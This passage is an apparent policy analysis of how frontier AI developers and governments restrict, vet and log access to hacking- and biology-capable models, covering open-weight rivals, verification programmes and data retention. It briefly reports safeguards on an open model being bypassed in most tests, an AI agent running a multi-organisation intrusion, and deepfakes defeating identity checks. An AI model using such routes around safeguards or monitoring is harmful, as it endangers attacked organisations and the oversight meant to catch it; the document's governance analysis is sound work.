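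The order doesn't explain the secrecy, but there are good reasons for it. Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, until a high score means little. The NSA could also test models on unpublished software flaws, which it could not disclose without helping attackers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could aim to score just below it.

Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is able to catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on money from the developers they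 would assess. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

This is a good answer to the argument for secrecy, because it adds a second opinion without publishing the test. But it would take extra time, and the centres would not be fully independent. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they could resist pressure from developers more easily than pressure from the agency whose judgment they were checking. Publishing a short account of each decision, with the kinds of ability tested and the reasons for the result, would also help. American officials already publish detailed hacking scores for Chinese models, so some openness is compatible with security.

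### How far behind the open-weight models are

Restricting access may achieve little if attackers can download something almost as good. This objection grew stronger in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that Kimi K3 matched or beat leading American models on at least one independent test. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, warned, "This is how you lose the AI race," and argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

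Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at hacking when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 produced a full exploit for none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best models managed 20 on average. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network if someone first gave it a way in.

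Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as time, by finding the earlier closed model that an open one now matches and counting back to its release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes this comparison for cyber ability, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the latest figure for general ability.

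| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

The estimates come from different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July. AISI's July comparison also matched the open models with closed ones from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

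GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, soon came close. It became available in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it too was strong at building complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in showing that a competitor's safeguards are weak, but less reason to exaggerate the model's ability, because it sells restricted access itself. GLM-5.3 still has clear limits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular, a record for an open model but behind the leaders.

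There is less evidence for biology, and no comparable figure in months. In the blog test of the patient-sample question, an expert graded the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%. The test used one harmless question and one grader, so it shows only that a scientist refused by one model can get a good answer from another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

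These comparisons may understate how well an open model can replace a permissive variant. If the variant's main advantage is that it refuses less, an attacker may settle for a somewhat weaker open model that refuses almost nothing. The open model may also be cheaper. In AISI's tests, one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's earlier Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

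### What a few months' delay is worth

The usual reply from developers is that even a short delay lets defenders repair flaws first. AISI also treats the delay as time to prepare, and Fasano and colleagues credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with giving Project Glasswing's partners a head start.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix, though, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. It built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each, and the fastest took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker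 to read files on their computer.

The experiment cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment. Attacks on the latest versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's developers repaired after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about as much and failed. Even so, the result weakens the simple argument that defenders will patch flaws before attackers can exploit them. A programme that justifies restricting access on the grounds that it gives defenders time should report how many repairs have reached users and how long they took, as well as how many flaws its partners found.

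Makers of open models have also taken steps to limit the danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot went further and removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without those measures. Sacks's prediction that nobody else would show restraint was therefore too strong, although the reduction was modest and K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor.

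Substitutes therefore limit how long a restriction is worth keeping, but matter less to whether a developer should impose one on a new model. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public made good sense in April, but by September it was denying defenders a tool while attackers could download a similar model, at least for building exploits.

### When to loosen or tighten

The clearest reason to loosen restrictions on a model is that an open model has become a close substitute. To check this, the developer should run both models through the same tests, with the same computing budget and with safeguards off. A match on one ability justifies lifting restrictions only on that ability. GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits, for example, is weak evidence that it can keep up with a restricted model through a long attack on a network.

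A developer can also loosen its restrictions when its safeguards improve. If independent testers cannot break the safeguards, the developer no longer has its original reason to withhold the whole model and can release it with the dangerous functions blocked. Needless refusals are a reason to adjust the filters, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, provided the model still refuses hazardous requests. OpenAI has said it expects to broaden access as it gets better at verifying users, limiting them to approved uses and spotting misuse. The developer of a hosted model can open a function to more users for a month, watch what happens and close it again.

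Restrictions should tighten when a new model does something its predecessors could not, such as producing full exploits where earlier models only crashed the program. They should also tighten when a safeguard weakens. SecureBio found that Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, went from refusing 88.5% of hazardous biology prompts to refusing about 80% in roughly a month. Testing only at launch would miss such a change, so a regulator should ask for repeated tests of the versions people are using. Confirmed misuse or a stolen password justifies tightening restrictions immediately, without waiting for a new test score.

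The executive order sets no conditions for ending a restriction. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a critique from June 2026, points out that the order never defines how long "early" access for trusted partners lasts, so a model could stay limited to favoured partners indefinitely. Leading developers might welcome that, because it would keep valuable tools from smaller competitors. When a developer imposes a restriction, it can address the suspicion that it wants to shut out competitors by publishing the test results that would lead it to lift the restriction and a date by which it will review it.

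## Vetting users and organisations

After deciding what to restrict, a developer has to decide who may use it. In April, Axios described OpenAI as moving away from limiting what its models can do and towards verifying who uses them, which makes the quality of the checks much more important. A check can try to establish four things about an applicant:

- identity, meaning that the applicant is the person or organisation they claim to be
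- affiliation, meaning that the person belongs to the organisation they name and may act for it
- legitimate purpose, meaning that they have lawful work that needs the restricted model
- trustworthiness, meaning that they will keep to that work and protect their access from other people

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. Larry Wayne Harris used a forged letterhead to buy plague bacteria in 1995, so checking his affiliation would have been more useful than checking his passport. Bruce Ivins, whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters, was an Army scientist with a legitimate reason to handle the spores, so only a judgement about his trustworthiness could have kept him away from them.

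Identity checks are still useful because they make it harder for a banned user to return under a new account and give investigators a name. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling biology models, borrows the idea from banks, which verify customers and then monitor their transactions. It argues that verified identities are needed to trace misuse to a person, and that monitoring is also needed to detect someone who turns to misuse gradually.

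### What each programme checks

Individuals who want OpenAI's security models can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the lower level. According to OpenAI, they must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in. Persona, an outside verification company, then checks their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the process includes a government ID and "trust signals" such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The published steps do not include proof of employment.

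OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a different route for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks", which the guide does not describe. Daybreak Red, the level with the permissive variants, needs separate approval. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that asking for identification and a professional use will not prevent all misuse.

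Anthropic publishes much more about the evidence it wants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels. Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware, is open to individuals and organisations that verify their identity, describe their work and state that they have basic account security. Red Team Access, for organisations that attack systems with permission in order to test them, requires proof of that work:

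- An in-house team must show that its employer has a real security programme, for example with a current security certificate. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and give evidence of its skill.
- An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.
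- A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and supply a redacted document or reference from recent client work.

These requirements would stop someone who set up a company last week. But they are better evidence of a firm's competence than of its honesty, since a criminal group could earn a CVE credit by reporting one flaw and keeping the rest secret. Anthropic sensibly prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

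Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and explain what Red Team Access does not let them do. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, which can in principle draw on information that no company has.

Some organisations reached this level another way. Anthropic itself chose the early partners in Project Glasswing, largely by how much damage an attack on them would do. For most of those added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Potential damage is a good measure of who needs help, but it does not show how well a partner supervises its staff. Glasswing partners are now moving to Specialized Access, and an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* exempted them from reapproval for current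 models.

The life-sciences programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its general models, asks for proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission. GPT-Rosalind applicants must show a clear public benefit and proper safety oversight. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

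Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The company had enrolled the first participants by August, according to its announcement *Expanding support for scientists*. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it now invites researchers to apply. Neither the August announcement nor *Made with Fable 5.1*, which first named the programme in September, gave admission criteria.

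| Programme | Identity | Affiliation | Purpose | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Government ID | No proof of employment in the published steps | Intended use | Device health and other signals |
| Daybreak, organisations | Business verification | Customer chooses its users | Description of the work | OpenAI's own suitability check |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Photo ID, plus registration details for organisations | An owner or administrator must apply for an organisation | Description of the work | Applicant's statement about account security |
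| Anthropic Red Team Access | As above | Customer chooses users from a named team | Evidence of testing work | Applicant's statement about security and background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | As above | As above | Authority to test critical systems | As above, plus a review with the US government |
| OpenAI biology access | Proof of identity | Proof of affiliation and authority | Research that fits the institution's mission | Applicant's statement about misconduct policies and staff controls |
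| GPT-Rosalind | Verification of the organisation | Authority to represent the organisation | Research with a public benefit | Review of governance and safety oversight |

The programmes check identity fairly directly, but they judge trustworthiness mainly by what applicants say about themselves, and a dishonest applicant would say the same things. These statements still give the developer a clear reason to end access if they prove false. OpenAI's biology terms, for example, treat false information as a serious breach of contract.

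### Letting the customer choose the people

Under delegated vetting, the developer approves an organisation and the organisation chooses who gets access. With Daybreak, access is off by default, and the customer's workspace owner turns it on for particular users or groups.

Anthropic limits delegation at its higher access levels. Red Team Access covers up to 75 people and Specialized Access up to 25, and the customer may add only members of the team it named in its application. Defense Access has no default limit, and a customer on Anthropic's Team subscription cannot restrict it to security staff because approval applies to every user in the organisation.

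The best argument for delegating vetting to employers is that they know their staff. *Know Your Scientist* points out that research institutions already vet scientists through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews, and proposes using those processes instead of building new ones. An employer can interview someone, call their referees and notice when their behaviour changes, while a developer with thousands of customers can do little of this.

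A regulator gives up several things in return, most obviously a list of people checked to a known standard. Everyone approved to handle select agents has passed the same FBI check. OpenAI could presumably produce a list of accounts, but the checks behind them would depend on the employer. A "background check" may mean months of inquiries at a bank but only a quick search of court records at a small testing firm.

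The regulator also loses an independent decision about who gets access, because an employer that has paid for a model and has work waiting has a reason to approve its own staff. And if a company quietly dismisses a tester for misusing a model, the next employer can give that person access again unless the developer recognises them.

A regulator could recover much of this without vetting every user centrally, by requiring each customer to keep a current list of named users, with the date and type of check each passed, and inspecting a sample. For the most dangerous access, individual government checks look feasible. Specialized Access allows at most 25 people per organisation, so even 200 organisations would have no more than 5,000 users, fewer than the select-agent programme already covers.

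### Why a good check still makes many mistakes

Almost everyone who applies to a trusted access programme is probably honest, so even a check that stops most malicious applicants can turn away far more legitimate ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them malicious, and the check stops 80% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the others. It would stop 8 attackers, admit 2, and turn away about 500 legitimate users.

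Now suppose the developer makes the check stricter, so that it stops 90% of malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 15% of legitimate ones.

| Illustrative result for 10,000 applicants | Original check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants stopped | 8 | 9 |
| Malicious applicants admitted | 2 | 1 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | About 500 | About 1,500 |
| Legitimate applicants admitted | About 9,490 | About 8,490 |

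The stricter check stops one more attacker and refuses about 1,000 more legitimate users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attacker could do with access. In OpenAI's test, removing the filters from a general model made almost no difference to how it responded to advanced attack requests, so an attacker admitted at that level would gain little help with them. The permissive variant completed nearly all of these requests, so wrongly admitting a user to it is far more serious.

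This is a good argument for having several levels. If only 500 of the 10,000 need the permissive variant, the developer can apply the stricter check to them alone and wrongly refuse about 75 people instead of 1,500. The others can get a less dangerous model after a quicker check.

The example also shows that a refusal is weak evidence that someone is malicious. The original check turns away about 508 people, of whom 8, or fewer than 2%, are malicious. A developer that shared its refusals with other companies as a list of suspected attackers would be wrong about nearly everyone on it.

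Letting rejected applicants try again helps attackers as well as honest applicants. Anthropic lets organisations and individuals reapply after seven days. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 20% chance of success on each one would have a 49% chance of succeeding within three, so about 5 of the 10 attackers would get in, along with almost all the honest applicants. Real attempts are not independent, since the same weakness may cause an application to fail every time and a reviewer can look at earlier ones. A developer should therefore check what has changed between each new application and the last.

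### Forged documents and synthetic faces

The 80% in the example is invented, and a regulator would need a measured figure. Both companies use Persona for remote checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says applicants must show an original government-issued photo ID, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital ID. They may also have to take a live selfie with a phone.

These rules about the type of document make a crude forgery harder to use, but an attacker could still hold up a well-made forged card. The rules also do little against an attacker who interferes with the camera feed so that the software receives a deepfake, a synthetic video of a face that matches the document. The selfie matters because a document alone shows only that the applicant is holding it, but Anthropic's wording leaves open how often it asks for a selfie. The check also fails if a genuine person passes it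 and then hands over the account.

Neither company tells applicants in its guidance how often forged documents or deepfakes pass the identity check. Persona's own figures would not be enough, because it sells the service. A regulator should ask for an independent test of the version in use, with separate results for forged cards and altered video. It should also ask how often the check rejects genuine documents from each country, since a system trained on few Kenyan driving licences, for example, may be worse at judging them.

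The inspector would also need access to Persona. Anthropic does not copy or store the ID images and selfies itself, although its staff can view the records through Persona's platform when they need to, for example to review an appeal. An inspector with a right to inspect only the developer's systems could therefore miss the evidence behind an approval.

Verification can also fail without any forgery. OpenAI has removed users after a fault in its own process, and it has left some applicants puzzled by refusals. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user reported having had access since April through a work account. That account could not meet OpenAI's new security requirement, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one. The user reported passing Persona's identity check on the new account, but was then told that OpenAI could not verify their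 identity or that the account was ineligible. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user described losing access a day after receiving a welcome email. These two forum posts show how hard it is for an applicant to tell an error from a deliberate decision, but they don't show how common such problems are, and some refusals may have been correct.

### Published criteria or case-by-case decisions

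The US government faces the same choice about openness when it approves "trusted partners", the organisations allowed early access to restricted models. Executive Order 14409 gives no public criteria for choosing them. Mingyan Liu, who called for independent assessors in an article for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes in the same article that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on an organisation's function, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Liu argues that without published criteria nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

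Under criteria based on function, access would depend on what an organisation does, such as supplying water or maintaining widely used software, instead of its size or connections. A small utility could then see that it qualified and challenge a refusal. An auditor could also check whether officials had treated similar organisations alike, which is very difficult when they decide case by case.

Case-by-case discretion also has advantages. Impostors can learn from published rules what to imitate, and the people who write the rules can't anticipate every suspicious combination of facts. Officials may also know something about an applicant that they cannot disclose. For example, a company might meet every published condition while an intelligence agency has good reason to think a hostile government controls it.

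The developers' practice falls between the two. In April, OpenAI called for "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet one of its current criteria for Daybreak is how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hard to measure objectively. Anthropic lists in detail the evidence it wants, but adds that supplying it doesn't guarantee approval.

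Liu's proposal is the better starting point, provided that an organisation's function is only the first test. An organisation that runs a power grid needs good defences, but it may not be able to keep a password safe. Under Anthropic's existing rules, operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an applicant for Specialized Access. Officials could publish the functions that make an organisation eligible and the security it must have, while keeping the signs of fraud secret. They could still refuse an applicant who met the published conditions, but they would have to record the reason where an auditor could read it.

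### Nationality and jurisdiction

Governments and developers often vet users by nationality or location. The select-agent rules use a person's nationality, while developers mostly use an organisation's location. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. GPT-Rosalind's route for academic laboratories is still open only to US universities.

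According to the October version of Anthropic's programme page, the company considers an applicant's legal and regulatory environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and the risk that someone could compel access. Even an honest company may have to hand over a password if its government orders it to. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A later version of the page, which covers Mythos 5.2, leaves out this list of reasons for caution, so applicants now have less guidance.

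OpenAI says Daybreak "isn't available in every region" but does not name the excluded regions in its troubleshooting guide. Yubico, which sells security keys, reported in its blog post *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI was also tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

Jurisdiction affects whether a government could seize access and whether police could pursue a user who misused it. Nationality is a poor guide to intent. Harris and Ivins were both American, so a blanket ban on foreigners would have stopped neither. It would also exclude people whose work protects Americans, such as a foreign maintainer of software used in US hospitals. US export law may still force a developer to consider nationality, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export.

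### Who is left out

Small organisations may be eligible for trusted access but struggle to meet its requirements. Most operators of critical infrastructure can use Anthropic's Defense Access, which aims to decide on applications within two days. From 15 December 2026, however, it will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods and no longer allow long-lived software keys. These are sensible precautions, but a rural water company with one part-time technician may need help to adopt them. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to seek subsidised access, though the subsidy doesn't guarantee approval.

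Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but both companies offer the access level for developing attacks only to organisations. OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals, though nobody can apply for one. The restriction makes some sense, because an individual has no employer to supervise them. But it excludes skilled people who have spent years finding serious flaws on their own, and encourages them to use open-weight models instead. A developer could admit some of them if a recognised sponsor, such as a university or a software foundation, agreed to take responsibility for their conduct.

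Unaffiliated biologists have even fewer options, since OpenAI's biology programmes all require an institution. This requirement is easier to justify than the limits on security researchers, because most serious laboratory work already takes place in institutions and a mistake in biology may be much harder to repair than a flaw in software.

Developers can help people who don't qualify by giving them the model's results without direct access to it. In August, Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access, because the user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. Its Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask for an attack. Anthropic now accepts applications from other companies that want to build similar defensive products, provided that their customers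 can't direct the model or see its raw output. Such products would suit a small utility well, but would be less useful to an independent researcher, who often needs to investigate things the product wasn't designed for.

### Renewals, job changes and appeals

An approval that was correct when granted may be wrong months later. Select-agent laboratories must renew their registration at least every three years. Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's onboarding guide gives an expiry date for approvals, although Anthropic can review or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to report any material change to the information they supplied, but this helps only if the customer notices the change and is willing to report it.

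A fixed renewal date would be a simple improvement. OpenAI has already imposed a new condition on existing users by giving individuals until 1 October 2026 to add a physical security key or lose access. Those who lose approval because of their security settings must verify their identity again and reapply. Annual renewal would be reasonable for ordinary defensive access. Organisations with access to the most permissive models could confirm their user lists every three months and submit new evidence each year.

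When an organisation holds the approval, an employee who leaves should lose access to the model along with their work account. OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic requires it for Specialized Access. Staff sign in through their employer's own system, so closing their work account can also end their access to the model. This works only if the employer closes the account promptly, and the developer may never learn that the person has left.

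An individual's approval can outlast the job that justified it. OpenAI's published steps for individuals do not include reporting a new employer, so a hospital's security analyst who moved to a company selling spyware could still have the same access the next day. Asking individuals to confirm their work every few months, and to report a new job within a week or two, would at least make concealing the change a breach.

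The companies also treat refused applicants differently. While Anthropic considers the rest of an application, it grants a lower level of access if the applicant qualifies. It suggests that refused applicants reapply with stronger evidence, and someone who repeatedly fails the identity check can ask its staff to look at the case. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

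Some of this secrecy is justified, because telling a forger which feature of a document looked wrong would help with the next forgery. This does not apply to applicants refused for their country, their line of work or a missing certificate. A developer could tell those applicants which published condition they failed and let a second reviewer reconsider the case. For suspected fraud, the reviewer could see the full evidence while the applicant receives only a general explanation.

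A regulator should ask how many refusals the developer reverses, and why. Nobody won an appeal against a select-agent refusal in 2024, but this is unsurprising when the grounds are matters of record, such as a criminal conviction. Purpose and trustworthiness are much vaguer grounds, so a developer judging them should expect to reverse some decisions. If it never reversed any, the regulator would have reason to suspect that nobody was seriously reconsidering them.

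## Keeping logs that an outsider can check

Approving an applicant shows, at best, that they looked suitable when they applied. To find out what they did afterwards, a regulator needs an audit log that records who used a system, when and for what, and that someone else can check later. A developer's log can be much fuller than the entry records of a select-agent laboratory. But a detailed log of a bank's security test also describes ways to break into the bank's systems, so customers have reason to worry about who holds it.

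### What a useful record contains

An inspector should be able to reconstruct an exchange from the log without relying on the developer's explanation. Most of the necessary fields help answer one of the regulator's first four questions about a trusted access programme.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Verified person, and the account or key they used | Who has access? |
| Organisation, access level and approved purpose | Who has access, and for what work? |
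| Model version and safeguard settings | What could this user get the model to do? |
| Request and answer, or a protected copy | What did they do with it? |
| Tool actions, such as commands run and machines contacted | What did they do with it? |
| Classifier decisions, including decisions to raise no alarm | Would anyone notice misuse? |
| Human review, with the reviewer, time, decision and reason | Would anyone notice, and how quickly? |
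| Changes to access, with the time each took effect | Can the developer stop access in time? |

The remaining question, who outside the company has checked, needs evidence from someone other than the developer.

Each log entry has to record the exact model version. An outsider who saw only "GPT-5.6" could not tell whether the user had GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced attack requests, or GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed nearly all of them.

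Tool actions matter because a model working as an agent can spend hours carrying out one short instruction. If the instruction is "Test this server", an investigator needs the commands and network addresses to see which server the model attacked and whether it got in. Agents can also pass work to each other. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic had documented in September. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions. To trace such an operation, an investigator needs every log entry to point back to the request and the person that started the work.

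A record of approved targets would make the log even more useful. In May, OpenAI wrote that expanding access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission. Before work begins, a customer could list the machines it is allowed to test, and software could check each address the model contacts against that list. This would supply the evidence of permission missing from OpenAI's live-server example.

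Developers already collect much of this information. Anthropic lets business customers export conversations, uploaded files, tool calls, logins and administrators' actions through its Compliance API. A regulator would still need the customer's agreement or a legal power to see these records.

### Why customers don't want the developer to keep it

A hospital that asks a model to examine its own network may need months to repair everything the model finds. If the developer stores the answers during that time, a thief could get the list of flaws from the developer without breaking into the hospital's systems. The hospital therefore has to trust the developer's security as well as its own.

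Many customers also have legal duties about who may read their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives privileged legal material and drug-safety reports as examples of such data. Letting another company store it can require the customer to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts.

These objections have led some organizations to limit their use of some models. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses to let it keep their exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule led Microsoft to restrict internal use, and that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests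 AI systems on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

Zero data retention meets these objections because the developer keeps nothing that could be stolen or read. But it limits automated checks to one request at a time, and some misuse is visible only across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary for a security worker, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

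Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". This claim is believable because the company stood to lose customers over the rule.

The case for keeping records is strongest for permissive variants, because the developer can rely much less on the model's refusals. A customer that cannot accept a record anywhere, even on its own servers, should not have a permissive variant.

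### What the developers keep now

Anthropic has the stricter rule for its restricted models. Its *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5.2 and its predecessors among the models for which the company keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days. The company then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule also applies when customers reach the model through another company's cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it blocks requests unless the customer has turned on data sharing with the model's provider.

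Anthropic has made a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's terms list only Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the generally available models with more safeguards, although the title of Willing's article suggests that the exception covers Mythos. A security team using Mythos 5.2 should therefore expect the 30-day rule to apply unless Anthropic has expressly agreed otherwise.

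OpenAI's log-keeping depends more on the individual contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include requests, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can have their content left out. OpenAI may withdraw that option from a customer for particular models, with written notice, and then keep the content in one of two ways. Under "Private Retention", it stores the content encrypted, and its staff do not review it unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read exchanges that its classifiers have flagged.

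| Arrangement | Where the requests and answers go | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for Mythos and Fable | Anthropic or its cloud partner stores them for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
| Anthropic, temporary exception for Fable | Anthropic does not store them | Nobody at Anthropic, after processing |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer can store them in its own cloud account | The customer's staff and automated monitoring |
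| OpenAI, default | OpenAI stores them for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI does not store them | Nobody at OpenAI, after processing |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer stores some of them | The customer's staff and automated monitoring |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI stores them in encrypted form | Automated monitoring, and staff only if the law requires it |
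| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may store those its classifiers flag | OpenAI's reviewers |

(OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review under all of its arrangements.)

OpenAI's data terms set no separate rule for permissive variants, so two organisations using the same model could leave very different records. A regulator should ask OpenAI how many organisations at the Daybreak Red level have zero data retention, and which form each one has.

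Thirty days is also short for an investigation, and far less than the three years that select-agent laboratories must keep records. If a user asked a model in June to find flaws and someone exploited one in September, the developer would normally have deleted the exchange before anyone knew to look for it.

### Letting the customer hold the log

OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a compromise in which the customer stores the text and the developer's software checks it for misuse. OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and entered public beta in November.

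Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, describes OpenAI's version. When a classifier flags an exchange, or the system samples one, the software encrypts the request and answer and saves them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

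This protects the hospital's list of flaws fairly well, but it gives an inspector an incomplete log. If a harmful exchange raises no alarm and the system does not sample it, nobody may have a copy. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. Gogia described the system as a way to detect misuse while protecting privacy, but said it was not a forensic record and OpenAI had never claimed it was.

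The companies also differ in who learns of an alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the underlying text if it wants to appeal. Anthropic sends its alerts, which it calls Safety Cases, to the customer, whose staff investigate them. These alerts contain no requests or answers, and Anthropic does not require its own employees to review them.

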